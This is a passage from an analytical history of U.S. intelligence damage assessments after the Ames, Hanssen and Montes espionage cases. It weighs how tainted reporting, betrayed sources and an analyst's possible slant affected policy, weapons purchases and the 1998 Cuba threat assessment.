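To judge the effect on weapons programmes, the team also started with a number of purchases from the period and examined whether controlled reporting had influenced them. This could reveal influence that the customers had forgotten. According to Deutch, the effect was negligible for some programmes and "measurable but only on the margin" for others.

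The team singled out three areas of analysis. The first was American general purpose forces, meaning conventional armies, aircraft and ships rather than long-range nuclear weapons, which were the subject of a report from the late 1980s. The second was a group of studies that had changed plans for where to base forces in a theatre of war and how to supply them. The third was research on cruise missiles and fighter aircraft, where tainted reports may have made the Soviet and later Russian programmes look more advanced than they were.

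Deutch thought Moscow had been trying to persuade the United States that it was still a superpower with strong military research, and probably hoped to influence what the Pentagon developed and bought. According to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996), the CIA and the Pentagon overestimated Russian military capability. Deutch told Congress that the tainted reporting "had a substantial role in shaping the debate", but did not claim that it had decided the outcome.

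The loss of genuine sources made the false impression harder to correct. Deutch said that Ames's betrayals had weakened the United States' understanding of how far Soviet and Russian military technology had declined in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They also made it harder to follow the struggle between Mikhail Gorbachev and communist hard-liners, and later to predict Boris Yeltsin's policy on nuclear proliferation and the other former Soviet republics. A well-placed agent in a design bureau might have revealed that a new fighter existed mainly on paper, but the KGB had arrested many of the people who could have passed on such information, while sources it controlled kept reporting.

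Moscow's motive for wanting to look stronger than it was is not obvious. Powers pointed out that the American military build-up under Reagan had helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union, so the Soviets would have hurt themselves by frightening the Pentagon into building more weapons. He suggested that the KGB might have been working against Gorbachev, who wanted to slow the arms race, and noted that the CIA had been slow to recognise Gorbachev as a real reformer. His theory would explain the motive, but he had no direct evidence for it. A weak country may also exaggerate its strength to deter an attack or to bargain from a better position.

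Combest, the Republican who chaired the House committee, saw no evidence that Soviet or Russian sources had passed "bogus" information. He believed the KGB had supplied genuine material to make its double agents credible. Deutch could still be right, because authentic plans for an advanced fighter, for instance, would mislead the Pentagon if the KGB left out that the factory had no money to build it.

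The team was more reassuring about arms control. Ames had given Moscow intelligence reports that American officials had prepared for the START talks on long-range nuclear weapons and for the talks on conventional forces in Europe. Soviet negotiators could have learned from them what the Americans knew and how well they could detect cheating. But the team found "no major instance" in which Soviet negotiators had used such knowledge to make the United States or its allies give up a military capability, or in which the Americans had accepted weaker verification than they otherwise would have.

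This finding is fairly believable because the United States did not depend on spies to check compliance with these treaties. When the Senate was considering the second START treaty, its intelligence committee listed satellite photographs, intercepted signals, on-site inspections and exchanged test data among the means of monitoring it. A false report from a controlled source would have had to be consistent with all of these. But the finding covers only "major" concessions, so there may have been smaller ones.

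### The dispute over what the reports had cost

The argument became public when Deutch testified on 31 October 1995. Specter, then running for president, called the news "mind-boggling" and said that Soviet disinformation had led the United States to spend billions of dollars on weapons it did not need. Members of Congress pointed to the F-22 fighter as a possible example. They also cited Soviet documents from suspect sources, which indicated that a new anti-aircraft missile had an additional capability. Those documents had prompted expensive work on aircraft radar.

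Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon solely because of a spy's report. Combest also argued that such a large bureaucracy could not be influenced that easily. Others added that weapons take so many years to develop that a small number of false reports could hardly affect the process. By 9 November Specter and Bob Kerrey, the Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate committee, were speaking more cautiously, saying that Congress was still trying to work out the effect. Specter would not concede that his first estimate had been too high.

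On 1 November, the Department of Defense announced its own review, led by General Kenneth Minihan, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. By 17 November, according to *The Washington Post*, his panel had found no policy or purchase that tainted intelligence had shaped "in and of itself". General James Clapper, who had run the agency until that year, told the House committee that the reports had not affected any decision about policy or weapons, and Haver agreed.

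Haver's agreement is the strongest part of this evidence, because his team had spent months on the question and had no weapons programme to defend. The Pentagon's panel had reached its view in about two weeks. Clapper had headed an agency that received and used the reports, so he was partly judging his own organisation's work.

The panel also asked whether a tainted report had shaped a decision by itself, a test that could easily miss harmful reports. Suppose that planners will pay for a new radar only if they think it more likely than not that a Soviet missile has a certain capability. Satellite photographs and intercepted signals lead them to put the chance at 40%, and a report from a controlled source raises it to 60%, so they buy the radar. The report did not shape the decision by itself, since it would not have led them to buy the radar without the other evidence, but they would not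 have bought the radar without the report either.

A weapon's whole cost should not be counted as damage just because a tainted report appears in its history, since the Pentagon might have bought the weapon anyway, perhaps a few years later. Specter quoted a defence official who put the cost of speeding up purchases at about $200 million. If that is right, the loss was far below Specter's figure of billions, though not negligible, and it fits Deutch's description of an effect on the margin. The official's figure covered only the cost of buying sooner, and a full estimate would also have to include any weapons that were never needed.

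Specter pressed for more of the assessment to be made public after critics in the intelligence agencies accused him of exaggerating. The CIA resisted, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the two sides negotiated until early December. Deutch then said that the tainted reports could have influenced research and purchasing programmes worth billions of dollars. He said the real cost was hard to determine, but the effect was probably limited to a few cases.

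Specter and Kerrey answered that the CIA still did not know how much damage Ames had done. They objected that the team had not fully reviewed all the reports from double agents, and that the State Department had taken no part in the survey of customers. The second objection was serious because, while the Pentagon could judge whether a report had affected a weapon, diplomats were better placed to know whether one had changed American policy towards Gorbachev or Yeltsin. Deutch himself said that Ames had done harm in that area. In early 1996 Specter still listed reports from tainted sources among the problems before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

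The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence eventually persuaded the State Department and the Pentagon to carry out their own damage assessments. In January 1997 it recorded that preliminary studies by both departments had found that the tainted reports played no significant role in any policy, doctrinal or budgetary decision. These findings answered the complaint about the State Department, at least provisionally, and weakened Specter's claim that billions of dollars had been wasted. But the committee warned that the true damage from Ames's disclosures might never be known.

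Nobody can rerun the decisions of the 1980s without the false reports. A more thorough review could have checked the reports that the team passed over, but it would still have had to ask officials what they would have done years earlier with different information, and they might not know.

### Deutch's changes

Deutch said his most urgent task was to restore the CIA's credibility with its customers. He announced an independent Customer Review Process for sensitive reports from human sources, under the National Intelligence Council, which prepares estimates on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies. Because the CIA's own officers had not followed the existing rule on warnings, Deutch had people outside the operations directorate help check the reports. The process was meant to tell customers more without intruding too far into operations, and he said both the directorate and its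 customers had agreed to it.

It was hard to decide how much to reveal about a source. A customer can judge a report better if he knows how the source got the information, when the CIA began to doubt him and what else he has reported. But each of those details also makes the source easier to identify, and Ames had just shown how much damage one reader with too much access could do. Deutch did not explain in his public statement how much the reviewers would learn about each source.

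Deutch also changed how the CIA tested its sources. Analysts and counterintelligence officers were to join operations officers in examining a source from the start of a case. An analyst who follows Soviet missiles can notice that a source's information has become vaguer, or that he now reports only what other sources have already confirmed. The operations officer who recruited the source may lack the technical knowledge to see this, and his career may have benefited from the recruitment. Deutch therefore wanted the agency to reward officers for the quality of their sources rather than the number.

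More broadly, Deutch replaced the top three levels of management and promised better record-keeping and computer security. Better records would have made the work of Haver's team much easier. Deutch's list of corrective steps also included the new National Counterintelligence Center at the CIA, headed by a senior FBI officer.

In December he said that whenever the CIA suspects a source is controlled, it should tell policymakers, review whether the source's information influenced any decision, and then decide whether anything needs to be done about it. Under this rule the CIA would have begun tracing the effects in 1986, while the reports were recent and the people who had used them were still in their jobs, rather than almost nine years later, when Haver's team began.

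Deutch was more lenient than his inspector general, Hitz, who had recommended holding twelve officers responsible, including the three former directors. Only one of the twelve still worked for the CIA, and Deutch reprimanded him. He banned two former officers from future employment, saying he would have dismissed them if they had still been there, and reprimanded or warned four more. He took no action against the other five.

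Deutch had decided to discipline only people who were directly responsible and had a chance to act. He contrasted this with military practice, where a commander may answer for whatever happens in his unit. His standard protected directors from blame for reports they had never seen. Kerrey disagreed because he thought the directors should have known about the tainted reports.

In January 1997, almost three years after Ames's arrest, the Senate committee reported that the CIA had overhauled its procedures for distributing reports from sensitive sources. The agency was still working on further damage assessments.

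## Robert Hanssen: dividing the losses among several traitors, since 2001

Woolsey had asked Haver's team to review the damage done by Ames. When the FBI arrested Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents, on 18 February 2001, reviewers learned that he too had been selling secrets to Moscow through most of the same years. Edward Lee Howard, the dismissed CIA trainee, had probably been talking to the KGB in 1985 as well. Any of the three could have betrayed a source lost in that period, and Ames and Hanssen had named several of the same people.

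The fullest public account of Hanssen's spying is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating the Espionage Activities* (2003). From 1979 to 1981 he sold secrets to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He volunteered to the KGB in October 1985, broke off in December 1991 and resumed in 1999 with the KGB's Russian successor, the SVR. In all, he betrayed dozens of human sources and handed over thousands of pages of documents, including American plans for nuclear war.

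### Access, dates and arrests

To assign a lost source to a particular traitor, investigators first list everyone who could have known who the source was. They then check whether each suspect had access while the case was running and was in touch with the other side before the first sign of trouble. Howard, for instance, left the CIA in 1983, so he could not have known about sources recruited after that. The speed of the arrests is also evidence. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), the quick arrests and executions of 1985 and 1986 suggested that the Soviets had detailed information from someone who knew about many cases. A source caught through his own carelessness would more likely have been watched for months first.

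The reliability of an access list depends on the records used to compile it. CIA investigators eventually found about forty employees, including Ames, who had known about all the sources lost in 1985 and 1986. The FBI could not draw up a useful list. In 1986 it set up a task force of six agents to find out how it had lost two KGB officers who were spying for it, and they found that as many as 250 people in the Washington field office alone had probably known about the cases. The task force investigated none of them, but reported in September 1987 that it had found no evidence of a spy in the FBI.

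Even a good list based on people's jobs might have missed Hanssen's early spying. Soon after moving to New York in 1978, while still on a criminal squad, he spent hours in an unguarded file room reading about Soviet espionage cases and worked out who some of the FBI's best sources were.

As the Ames reviewers knew, the other side may also let a betrayed operation continue. Hanssen gave the KGB a complete list of American double-agent operations, yet in 1993 he noticed that the GRU was still dealing with double agents he had exposed. Puzzled, he approached a GRU officer in a garage to ask why, but the officer turned him away. The KGB may not have told the GRU, or the GRU may have kept the cases going to hide what it knew, and either way the operations would have looked successful to the Americans.

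### Martynov, whom Ames and Hanssen both betrayed

Valeriy Martynov was a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in Washington whom the FBI had recruited in the early 1980s. Ames named him to the KGB in June 1985. That October Hanssen also named him, along with Sergey Motorin and Boris Yuzhin, two other KGB officers who had worked for the Americans. In November the KGB sent Martynov home as an escort for Vitaly Yurchenko, a defector who had changed his mind. The KGB arrested Martynov in Moscow and executed him in 1987. The FBI did not learn until late 1986 that he and Motorin were under arrest.

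Both traitors had the necessary access, since Ames was handling Soviet counterintelligence at the CIA and Hanssen had just spent two years in the FBI's Soviet Analytical Unit. Both named Martynov before his arrest. The KGB acted about five months after Ames's message and only a few weeks after Hanssen's, but this timing is weak evidence that Hanssen's letter prompted the arrest. The KGB could not arrest Martynov in Washington and needed an excuse to bring him home, so there would probably have been a delay anyway. Motorin's case is slightly better evidence that the letter mattered. He had gone back to Moscow early in 1985, and by most accounts the KGB left him free until late that year, although Ames had named him in June. The KGB may have been waiting for confirmation, or simply gathering evidence.

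Ames and Hanssen both betrayed Martynov, and he would probably have died if only one of them had. Asking whether he would have lived without Ames's betrayal, or without Hanssen's, therefore leads to the conclusion that neither man caused his death, which is plainly wrong. The Office of the Inspector General more sensibly describes Hanssen as confirming what Ames had already passed on and contributing to the executions.

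These dates mattered less in court than they did to the damage assessors. In the U.S. government's *Government Proffer in Support of Detention* (2001), which asked the court to keep Hanssen in jail, prosecutors conceded that Ames had named the three officers months earlier, but pointed out that Hanssen could not have known this. His attempt to get them killed to protect himself was enough to show how serious his crime was. Assessors such as the Ames team have to treat Martynov's reports as suspect from the earlier date, June 1985.

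### The case against Brian Kelley

Ames's debriefing had left three major losses unexplained, and the KGB had also discovered operations that he had no known way of learning about. In Deseret News' *Mole hunters tracked Hanssen*, a former intelligence official describes one such operation that belonged entirely to the FBI, and calls it "inconceivable" that Ames knew of it. In 1989 someone also told the KGB that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying. The KGB warned Bloch, and prosecutors never charged him.

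These losses pointed to another spy but did not show which agency he worked for. A source in Russian intelligence then reported a mole in the CIA. According to *Former CIA Counterintelligence Chiefs Weigh in on The Fourth Man* (Sulick, Webb and Kelton, 2023), the source was describing Hanssen but had the wrong agency. The FBI's search, codenamed GRAYSUIT, settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer who had worked on the Bloch case. The Office of the Inspector General thought this was an understandable place to start, given what the FBI knew at the time.

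Investigators then read almost everything as evidence against Kelley, as David Wise describes in *Spy* (2002). When agents secretly searched his house, they found a map of a local park with times written on it and took it for a plan for meeting the Russians, though Kelley used the map for jogging. They sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was in danger and offer him an escape plan. Kelley reported the visit to the CIA the next day. He also passed a polygraph test, but the investigators treated his calm as the mark of a very skilled spy. Nosenko's interrogators had reasoned the same way. In August 1999 the FBI confronted Kelley and questioned members of his family, and the CIA put him on leave for well over a year.

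The FBI also sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that called Kelley a major KGB spy and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. The report left out weaknesses in the evidence, and several senior FBI managers let it go out although they doubted its conclusion. Throughout the search, the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. Institutional pride probably played a part, but so did the records. The joint CIA and FBI report of March 1993 had listed forty CIA employees with access to the lost cases, whom investigators could check one by one, but it had no comparable list for the FBI.

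The mistake also did new damage. In the spring of 1999 Hanssen came across the investigation's files in the FBI's computer system, and within a day he had the suspect's name. He later told questioners that he decided to warn the Russians to "save" the CIA man, though he was also badly in debt and enjoyed the excitement. Over the next two years he gave the SVR information about two FBI sources in the Russian services and the names of several people under investigation for espionage.

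The FBI identified Hanssen late in 2000, after a Russian source supplied original documents from the KGB's file on its anonymous American spy. The source also supplied a recording of a telephone call, in which investigators recognised Hanssen's voice, and a plastic bag with two of his fingerprints on it. The FBI later cleared Kelley.

### One damage assessment and two other inquiries

When he announced the arrest, FBI director Louis Freeh said that no formal damage assessment could have begun earlier without endangering the investigation. A CIA-led team then took on the work. Paul Redmond, a retired CIA officer who had led the hunt for Ames, served on the team, and Sulick and colleagues say that he oversaw it. In May 2002, fifteen months after the arrest, the team was still trying to confirm what Hanssen had told it. The government has not published the assessment or announced when it was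 finished. According to Lee's *Memorandum Order*, a defendant who faced the death penalty in another espionage case asked the court for the Hanssen assessment and nine others.

The public evidence of what Hanssen betrayed comes mostly from the prosecution, including the statement of facts and plea agreement in the Justice Department's *NSD Electronic Reading Room*, and from two inquiries with other purposes. William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, chaired one of them, the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs. Its seven members and 35 staff interviewed about 400 people and spoke to Hanssen four times. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), which appeared thirteen months after the arrest, states that nobody had asked the commission to assess the damage. It estimates that he handed over 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks, but most of its detail is in classified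 appendices.

The Justice Department's inspector general investigated why the FBI had failed to catch Hanssen. His team of ten read more than 368,000 pages, held over 200 interviews and finished in August 2003. The full 674-page report is top secret, but there is also a 383-page secret version and a 31-page public summary. The first of the report's 21 recommendations was for a permanent unit at FBI headquarters devoted solely to finding spies inside the bureau, partly by explaining lost sources and operations that had stopped producing for no apparent reason. The FBI created a unit but gave it two other programmes to run. The inspector general still objected in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) that this weakened the unit.

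### Hanssen as a witness

Hanssen faced 21 charges, 14 of which carried a possible death sentence. In July 2001 he pleaded guilty to 15 counts and promised to cooperate "fully, truthfully and completely". In return the government agreed not to seek the death penalty and let his wife keep an FBI pension worth nearly $40,000 a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Question FBI Spy's Candor* (2002). The government also avoided a trial at which secrets might have come out. By the following May, according to his lawyer, Hanssen had given about 200 hours of interviews on some 75 days.

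Hanssen's questioners could check his answers against the KGB's file. But Time reported that the file stopped abruptly in 1991, so it could not help with his last two years of spying, and it did not cover his earlier work for the GRU. The FBI had also published much of what it knew. Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* describes 27 letters Hanssen sent and 22 packages he left for the Russians. Anyone who had read it could give answers that matched the file without revealing anything new.

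His admissions about matters the government did not know are therefore better evidence. Hanssen told federal investigators that he had spied before 1985, which they had not known, and that in those years he had identified Dmitri Polyakov to the GRU. Polyakov, a GRU general codenamed Top Hat, had spied for the United States since the early 1960s. Until Hanssen's admission, American officials had blamed Polyakov's death on Ames, who named him in 1985. Hanssen had no obvious reason to claim responsibility for another execution, just as Philby had none to admit betraying Volkov.

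The admission meant that Polyakov was first betrayed about five years earlier than the assessors had thought. He had returned to Moscow from his last foreign posting in 1980, so there may not have been many later reports to re-examine. But the Ames team had started its review with reports from January 1985, so it would have missed any from the years in between. It is still unclear why the Soviets did not arrest him until 1986. The GRU may have doubted an anonymous informer or wanted to avoid the scandal of exposing one of its generals. The Webster commission says he was executed in 1986, but most accounts give 1988.

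The agencies disagreed about whether Hanssen was telling the truth. The FBI found that his answers generally matched its evidence and were sometimes damaging to him. The damage assessment team suspected that he was using a poor memory as an excuse to avoid questions or hide things. The inspector general found him contradictory and illogical, especially about money, his motives and the importance of what he had done. One interview about a doubtful polygraph result became so heated that Hanssen seemed to lunge at a questioner.

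The groups disagreed partly because they wanted different information. The FBI could check a date or a hiding place against the file, while the damage team needed information that was not in it. Hanssen's memory may also have been as poor as he claimed. He told the Webster commission that before some deliveries he took whatever came to hand, and the last big one contained 500 to 1,000 sheets. In May 2002, prosecutors decided that they would have to prove a complete failure to cooperate to cancel the agreement, and that they could not do so when the agencies disagreed. A judge sentenced Hanssen to life imprisonment on 10 May.

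Ames's questioners had a harder task than Hanssen's in one respect, because they had no record of his conversations with the KGB in Rome. Hanssen never met his KGB handlers and sent them almost everything on paper or disk, so for 1985 to 1991 the KGB file could fill gaps in his memory. Both men had a wife to protect, which gave them a reason to talk but not to volunteer anything nobody would otherwise discover. Prosecutors made the treatment of Rosario Ames, who had pleaded guilty to helping her husband, depend partly on his cooperation.

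Howard died in Moscow in 2002, Hanssen in a Colorado prison in June 2023 and Ames in a Maryland prison in January 2026. Investigators can no longer ask Ames which other cases he passed on, or Hanssen what else he told the GRU, though the answers may still be in Russian archives. If a new defector reports that the KGB knew about some operation in 1987, they cannot ask either man whether he betrayed it.

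### The claim of a fourth man

Robert Baer, a former CIA officer, argued in *The Fourth Man* (2022) that another Russian spy, senior to Ames, had worked in the CIA and was never caught. His main sources were three retired CIA officers and a retired FBI analyst, who suspected Paul Redmond. Redmond denies the accusation, and no prosecutor has charged him.

According to The Daily Beast's *Inside the Hunt for Russia's 'Fourth Man' Within the CIA*, some losses did not fit Ames, Howard or Hanssen. The Russian source whom Baer calls Max also said that the mole attended meetings of the heads of the CIA's operational divisions and had seen a set of cards with sensitive operational details. Baer's sources thought Max's description pointed to Redmond. But The Cipher Brief's *Book Review* notes that nobody Baer interviewed could remember when or where Max made his claim about a more senior spy.

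Redmond replies in *The Ghost of Angleton* (2023) that dozens of more junior people attended those meetings and that colleagues who worked on the files remember no such cards. He also asks why a Russian spy would have started the investigation that caught Ames, or left Max and another Russian source alive to expose him. Sulick and colleagues add that Baer's CIA sources had retired before investigators established in 2000 that the man Max had described was Hanssen. Richard Rita, who later headed the CIA's mole-hunting unit and wrote its classified history, also rejects the accusation in the CIA's *Former Intelligence Officer Responds to The Fourth Man*.

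Redmond's defenders have the better case, although they are his former colleagues and much of their evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check it. Unexplained losses correctly pointed to another spy after Ames, but that inference is weaker after Hanssen. It assumes a complete account of what three traitors betrayed, although two had doubtful memories and the Americans never questioned the third after he fled. It also assumes that no source was caught by surveillance or through his own mistakes. Another mole is still possible, and Sulick and colleagues do not claim that the CIA has caught every spy, but the public evidence gives no good reason to think the mole was Redmond.

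### The losses in China

*The New York Times* reported in May 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012, and had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in all. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2018 that about 30 had been executed. Both relied on unnamed current or former officials. Some investigators blamed a traitor, while others thought the Chinese had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with its sources.

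The leading suspect was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who had left the CIA in 2007. Chinese intelligence officers offered him money in April 2010, a few months before the losses began. In 2012 FBI agents searched his hotel rooms and found notebooks containing the true names of CIA sources. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to pass secrets to China, and a judge sentenced him to nineteen years. The charge did not require prosecutors to prove that any source had died because of him.

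The communications system is also a plausible cause. It hid its messaging tools in ordinary-looking websites on topics like sport and news. In 2022 Reuters and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that the sites shared so many technical features that someone who found one could find hundreds more. Citizen Lab identified 885. Iran had reportedly discovered the system before the Chinese losses began.

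Investigators with the full list of lost sources could test the two explanations against each other. If Lee was responsible, the victims should be people whose files he could have seen before 2007, however they communicated with the CIA. If the websites were responsible, the victims should be people who used them, including some recruited after Lee had left. Some sources would fit both explanations, because a name from Lee could have led Chinese officers to watch which websites that person visited. Martynov's loss similarly fitted both Ames and Hanssen. The CIA has not published the list or its conclusions.

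## Ana Montes: reviewing an analyst's own judgements, 2001 to 2005

Ames and Hanssen sold secrets that other people had collected. Ana Montes also gave secrets away, but she wrote much of what the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sent its customers about Cuba. She was already a Cuban agent when she joined the agency in September 1985. She took over its Cuba work in February 1993 and kept it until the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. Reviewers therefore had to assess the conclusions in her reports as well as find out what she had told Havana.

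### An analyst who memorised secrets

The main public account of Montes's spying is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), which the government has released with long passages removed. In 1984 Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student, angry about American support for the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. A fellow student introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer in New York that December, and she agreed at once to help. At the DIA she memorised what she read and wrote it down afterwards. Every two or three weeks she met a Cuban handler, usually in a Washington restaurant. The inspectors found no evidence that she ever carried a classified document out of the building.

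It was hard to list what Montes had given away because the assessors had mainly her own recollection and the records of what she was cleared to see. In Hanssen's case, the FBI could compare his answers with the KGB's file on him. Montes said she had refused to look for secrets outside her assigned subjects. Even if that was true, she had access to virtually everything on Cuba, a senior DIA official told The Washington Times. The official said she could also tell the Cubans what the United States did not know about their forces.

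Her influence on other people's thinking is even harder to trace. She briefed senior officials and worked on the directives that set out what American intelligence officers should find out about Cuba. In February 1996 Cuban fighter jets shot down two light aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group based in Florida. For about two weeks afterwards, Montes was a Cuba expert on the Pentagon's task force.

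According to a colleague, Montes had arranged a meeting the day before the shootdown between American officials and representatives of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research institute that had just sent retired American officers to Cuba. About a day after the shootdown, someone from the institute told the press that the American government shared the blame. The colleague suspected that Cuban intelligence had arranged the whole sequence to influence American opinion, and reported Montes in April. A DIA investigator interviewed her that November but could not substantiate the accusation. If the colleague was right, a search of her papers for false statements would not have revealed what she had done.

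### Forty months to a damage assessment

On 13 October 2000 DIA investigators showed the FBI that Montes fitted the profile of a Cuban spy the bureau was looking for. She stayed in her job for eleven more months while the FBI gathered evidence, and the DIA could not safely warn the people who read her work. The National Intelligence Council accepted her for a fellowship in November 2000, and the DIA froze all transfers to keep her from moving there. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the DIA's director insisted that she be arrested before the bombing of Afghanistan began, because she was about to join a team working on the campaign.

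George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, ordered a damage assessment on 17 April 2002, a month after Montes pleaded guilty and almost seven months after her arrest. Woolsey had ordered the Ames assessment seventeen days after Ames's arrest. Tenet had given Montes an award for her work on Cuba some years before, when he was deputy director. He assigned the assessment to the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive, which coordinated American defences against foreign spies, and approved the team's terms of reference on 6 August. Officials questioned Montes under her plea agreement from the spring of 2002 to mid-2004. The office issued its classified assessment in January 2005, forty months after her arrest, twice as long as Haver's team had taken in the Ames case.

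The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General summarised the terms of reference as focusing on the secrets that Montes had put at risk and possibly betrayed between 1985 and 2001. In that summary, the office did not mention a review of what she had written.

The evidence for a review of Ana Montes's analysis comes from The Washington Times, which interviewed a DIA official in February 2003 on condition of anonymity. The official said that reviewers were checking every product Montes had helped to write for signs of slant. The newspaper itself described a narrower check of some of her hundreds of reports, to see whether she had supplied disinformation. Disinformation is false material planted deliberately, whereas an analyst can slant a paper using only true statements. The government has not announced which of these checks it carried out, how many papers it reviewed or what it found.

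### How a reviewer could find slant

A slanted paper may contain no errors, so reviewers would need to collect the raw reports that had reached Montes before she wrote each paper, and see which ones she used and which she left out. They could then compare each paper with what analysts at other agencies had written from the same reports.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Montes received twenty reports on Cuban chemical warfare training, of which twelve described routine defensive drills and eight suggested something worse. A paper that cited all twelve but only one of the eight could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead its reader. One such paper might reflect a reasonable judgement about which reports were reliable. If reviewers found the same imbalance in thirty papers, always favouring Havana, they would have good evidence of slant, though not of intent.

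The surviving records may not have allowed this. The inspectors reviewed more than 250,000 pages for their own inquiry and still could not be sure they had everything. Letters, informal notes and meeting records from before computers were common may have been thrown away.

In the released text, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reaches no conclusion about whether Montes slanted her work. Its eleven findings concern security matters such as polygraph tests, applicant vetting and agencies' failure to share information. The lack of a conclusion is weak evidence that her analysis was sound, because Congress had asked the inspectors about security failures. They also advised readers to consult the damage assessment for the full extent of her espionage.

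In its comments, the DIA complained that the draft neglected the role of deception in the Montes case and other Cuban operations. The agency wanted to add that its investigators had built a convincing picture of how Cuban intelligence used deception to support its agents. But the proposed sentence was about protecting agents, so it does not show that the agency had found deception in Montes's papers.

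### Her denial

Montes told her questioners that she had not slanted her reporting and had tried very hard not to say or write anything she could not support with the available intelligence. This is plausible because an analyst who kept making unsupported claims in Cuba's favour would have attracted attention, and Montes was a careful spy.

She was also an unreliable witness. She insisted that the Cubans had played no part in her decision to apply to the DIA, but her lawyer had told prosecutors during plea negotiations that the Cubans had directed her to the agency and helped with her application. In 1991 she admitted to security officials that she had given the DIA false information when she applied, and a reviewer noted her tendency to twist the truth.

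Her denial could also have been sincere but mistaken. Montes told questioners that she did not consider Cuba an enemy of the United States, or even a threat to it. An analyst who believes this will tend to find reassuring reports more convincing than alarming ones, without meaning to deceive anyone. A loyal analyst with the same opinions could have made the same errors.

### The 1998 assessment of the Cuban threat

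Critics of Montes most often cite *The Cuban Threat to U.S. National Security* (1998). Congress requested the report in November 1997, and William Cohen, the defense secretary, had the Defense Intelligence Agency prepare it. It describes how Cuba's armed forces decayed after the Soviet bloc collapsed and subsidies from Moscow ended, becoming a "stay-at-home force that has minimal conventional fighting ability". The agency concluded that Cuba posed no significant military threat to the United States or its neighbours. It also judged that Cuban laboratories could support at least the research stage of a biological weapons programme.

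Writers disagree about how much of the report Montes wrote. Americas Quarterly's *The Spies Nobody Knows* calls it a "discredited report" that she prepared. *Ana Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight*, a summary of the case by the Center for Free Cuba, an advocacy group, also presents her as its drafter. In a May 2002 speech, John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said only that she had helped draft it. Bolton's version is the safest, since the DIA's leading Cuba analyst would almost certainly have worked on the report. Outsiders cannot tell which sentences she wrote because the agency has not published the drafts.

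The DIA coordinated the text with the CIA, the National Security Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and Southern Command, the military headquarters for Latin America. The Department of Defense's *Text of Transmittal Letter* (1998), Cohen's letter to the Senate, also lists the National Intelligence Council. Cohen's office also consulted the Joint Staff, the National Security Council and the State Department's Latin America bureau. In coordination, one agency usually writes a draft, the others object to what they cannot accept, and they all negotiate the wording.

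Defense Secretary William Cohen was more worried about Cuba than the DIA was. *Cuban Military Weak, Report Says*, a news agency story published in The Spokesman-Review in late March 1998, reported that the classified version of the DIA's assessment found no threat to American security and played down chemical and biological risks. The assessment was due in Congress the following Tuesday, but Cohen did not send it until 6 May. In the Department of Defense's *Secretary Cohen Forwards Cuban Threat Assessment to Congress* (1998), he accepted that the conventional threat had decreased but listed several remaining concerns, the first being Cuba's use as a base for spying on the United States. He did not know that Ana Montes, the DIA's leading Cuba analyst, was a Cuban spy.

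### Whether later evidence supported it

The main judgement, about Cuba's conventional forces, has held up well. It rested largely on facts that people outside the DIA could check, such as the end of Soviet subsidies and the condition of Cuban aircraft and ships. General Charles Wilhelm, who headed Southern Command, said publicly in 1998 that Cuba's forces could not operate beyond the island. Cuba did not attack any of its neighbours in the years that followed.

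The judgement about biological weapons was more controversial. In his 2002 speech, Bolton claimed that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort, and partly blamed Montes for the milder language of the 1998 assessment. The American intelligence agencies then re-examined the question without her. In 2004 they retreated from Bolton's claim, and in August 2005 the State Department told Congress that the agencies unanimously considered it unclear whether Cuba had such a programme or had ever had one. That conclusion was much closer to the 1998 assessment than to Bolton's claim.

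The later analysts may have inherited some of their views from Montes, but this cannot explain all the scepticism. Christian Westermann, a State Department analyst, objected early in 2002 to wording that Bolton's office had proposed. He specialised in biological weapons rather than Cuba, so he is unlikely to have taken his opinion from her.

American officials were again describing Cuba as a threat in 2026. That May, WLRN's *U.S. intelligence shows Cuba acquiring 300+ drones, weighs possible U.S. attack* (2026) summarised an Axios story in which an unnamed official called Cuba's drones and the presence of Iranian advisers in Havana "a growing threat". Brian Fonseca, a Cuba specialist at Florida International University, argued in an article carried by To Vima that the Cuban military would never strike first. Neither claim has much bearing on whether the 1998 assessment was right, because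 Cuba could have acquired new weapons since then.

The State Department published a harsher report on Cuba in July 2026. The America First Policy Institute, which shares the department's view of the danger, says the department called Cuba a massive threat because of its espionage, influence operations and support for hostile groups. The American Security Project, which criticises the report, says the department claims Cuba is already operating against the United States without using conventional forces. If both summaries are accurate, the department's case rests mainly on activities other than conventional military power, so it does not contradict the main finding of 1998.

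### The argument over her influence

Several officials thought that Montes or her agency had made Cuba look less dangerous than it was. The Washington Times reported that DIA officials had complained for years that the agency's work on Cuba was biased towards portraying Havana as harmless. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *The President's New Cuba Policy and U.S. National Security*, Simmons (2015) argued that Americans underestimate and misunderstand Cuba. He had worked on the Montes case as a DIA counterintelligence officer, so he knew the evidence well, but his specialty was Cuban espionage, and his testimony does not show that the DIA misjudged Cuba's army.

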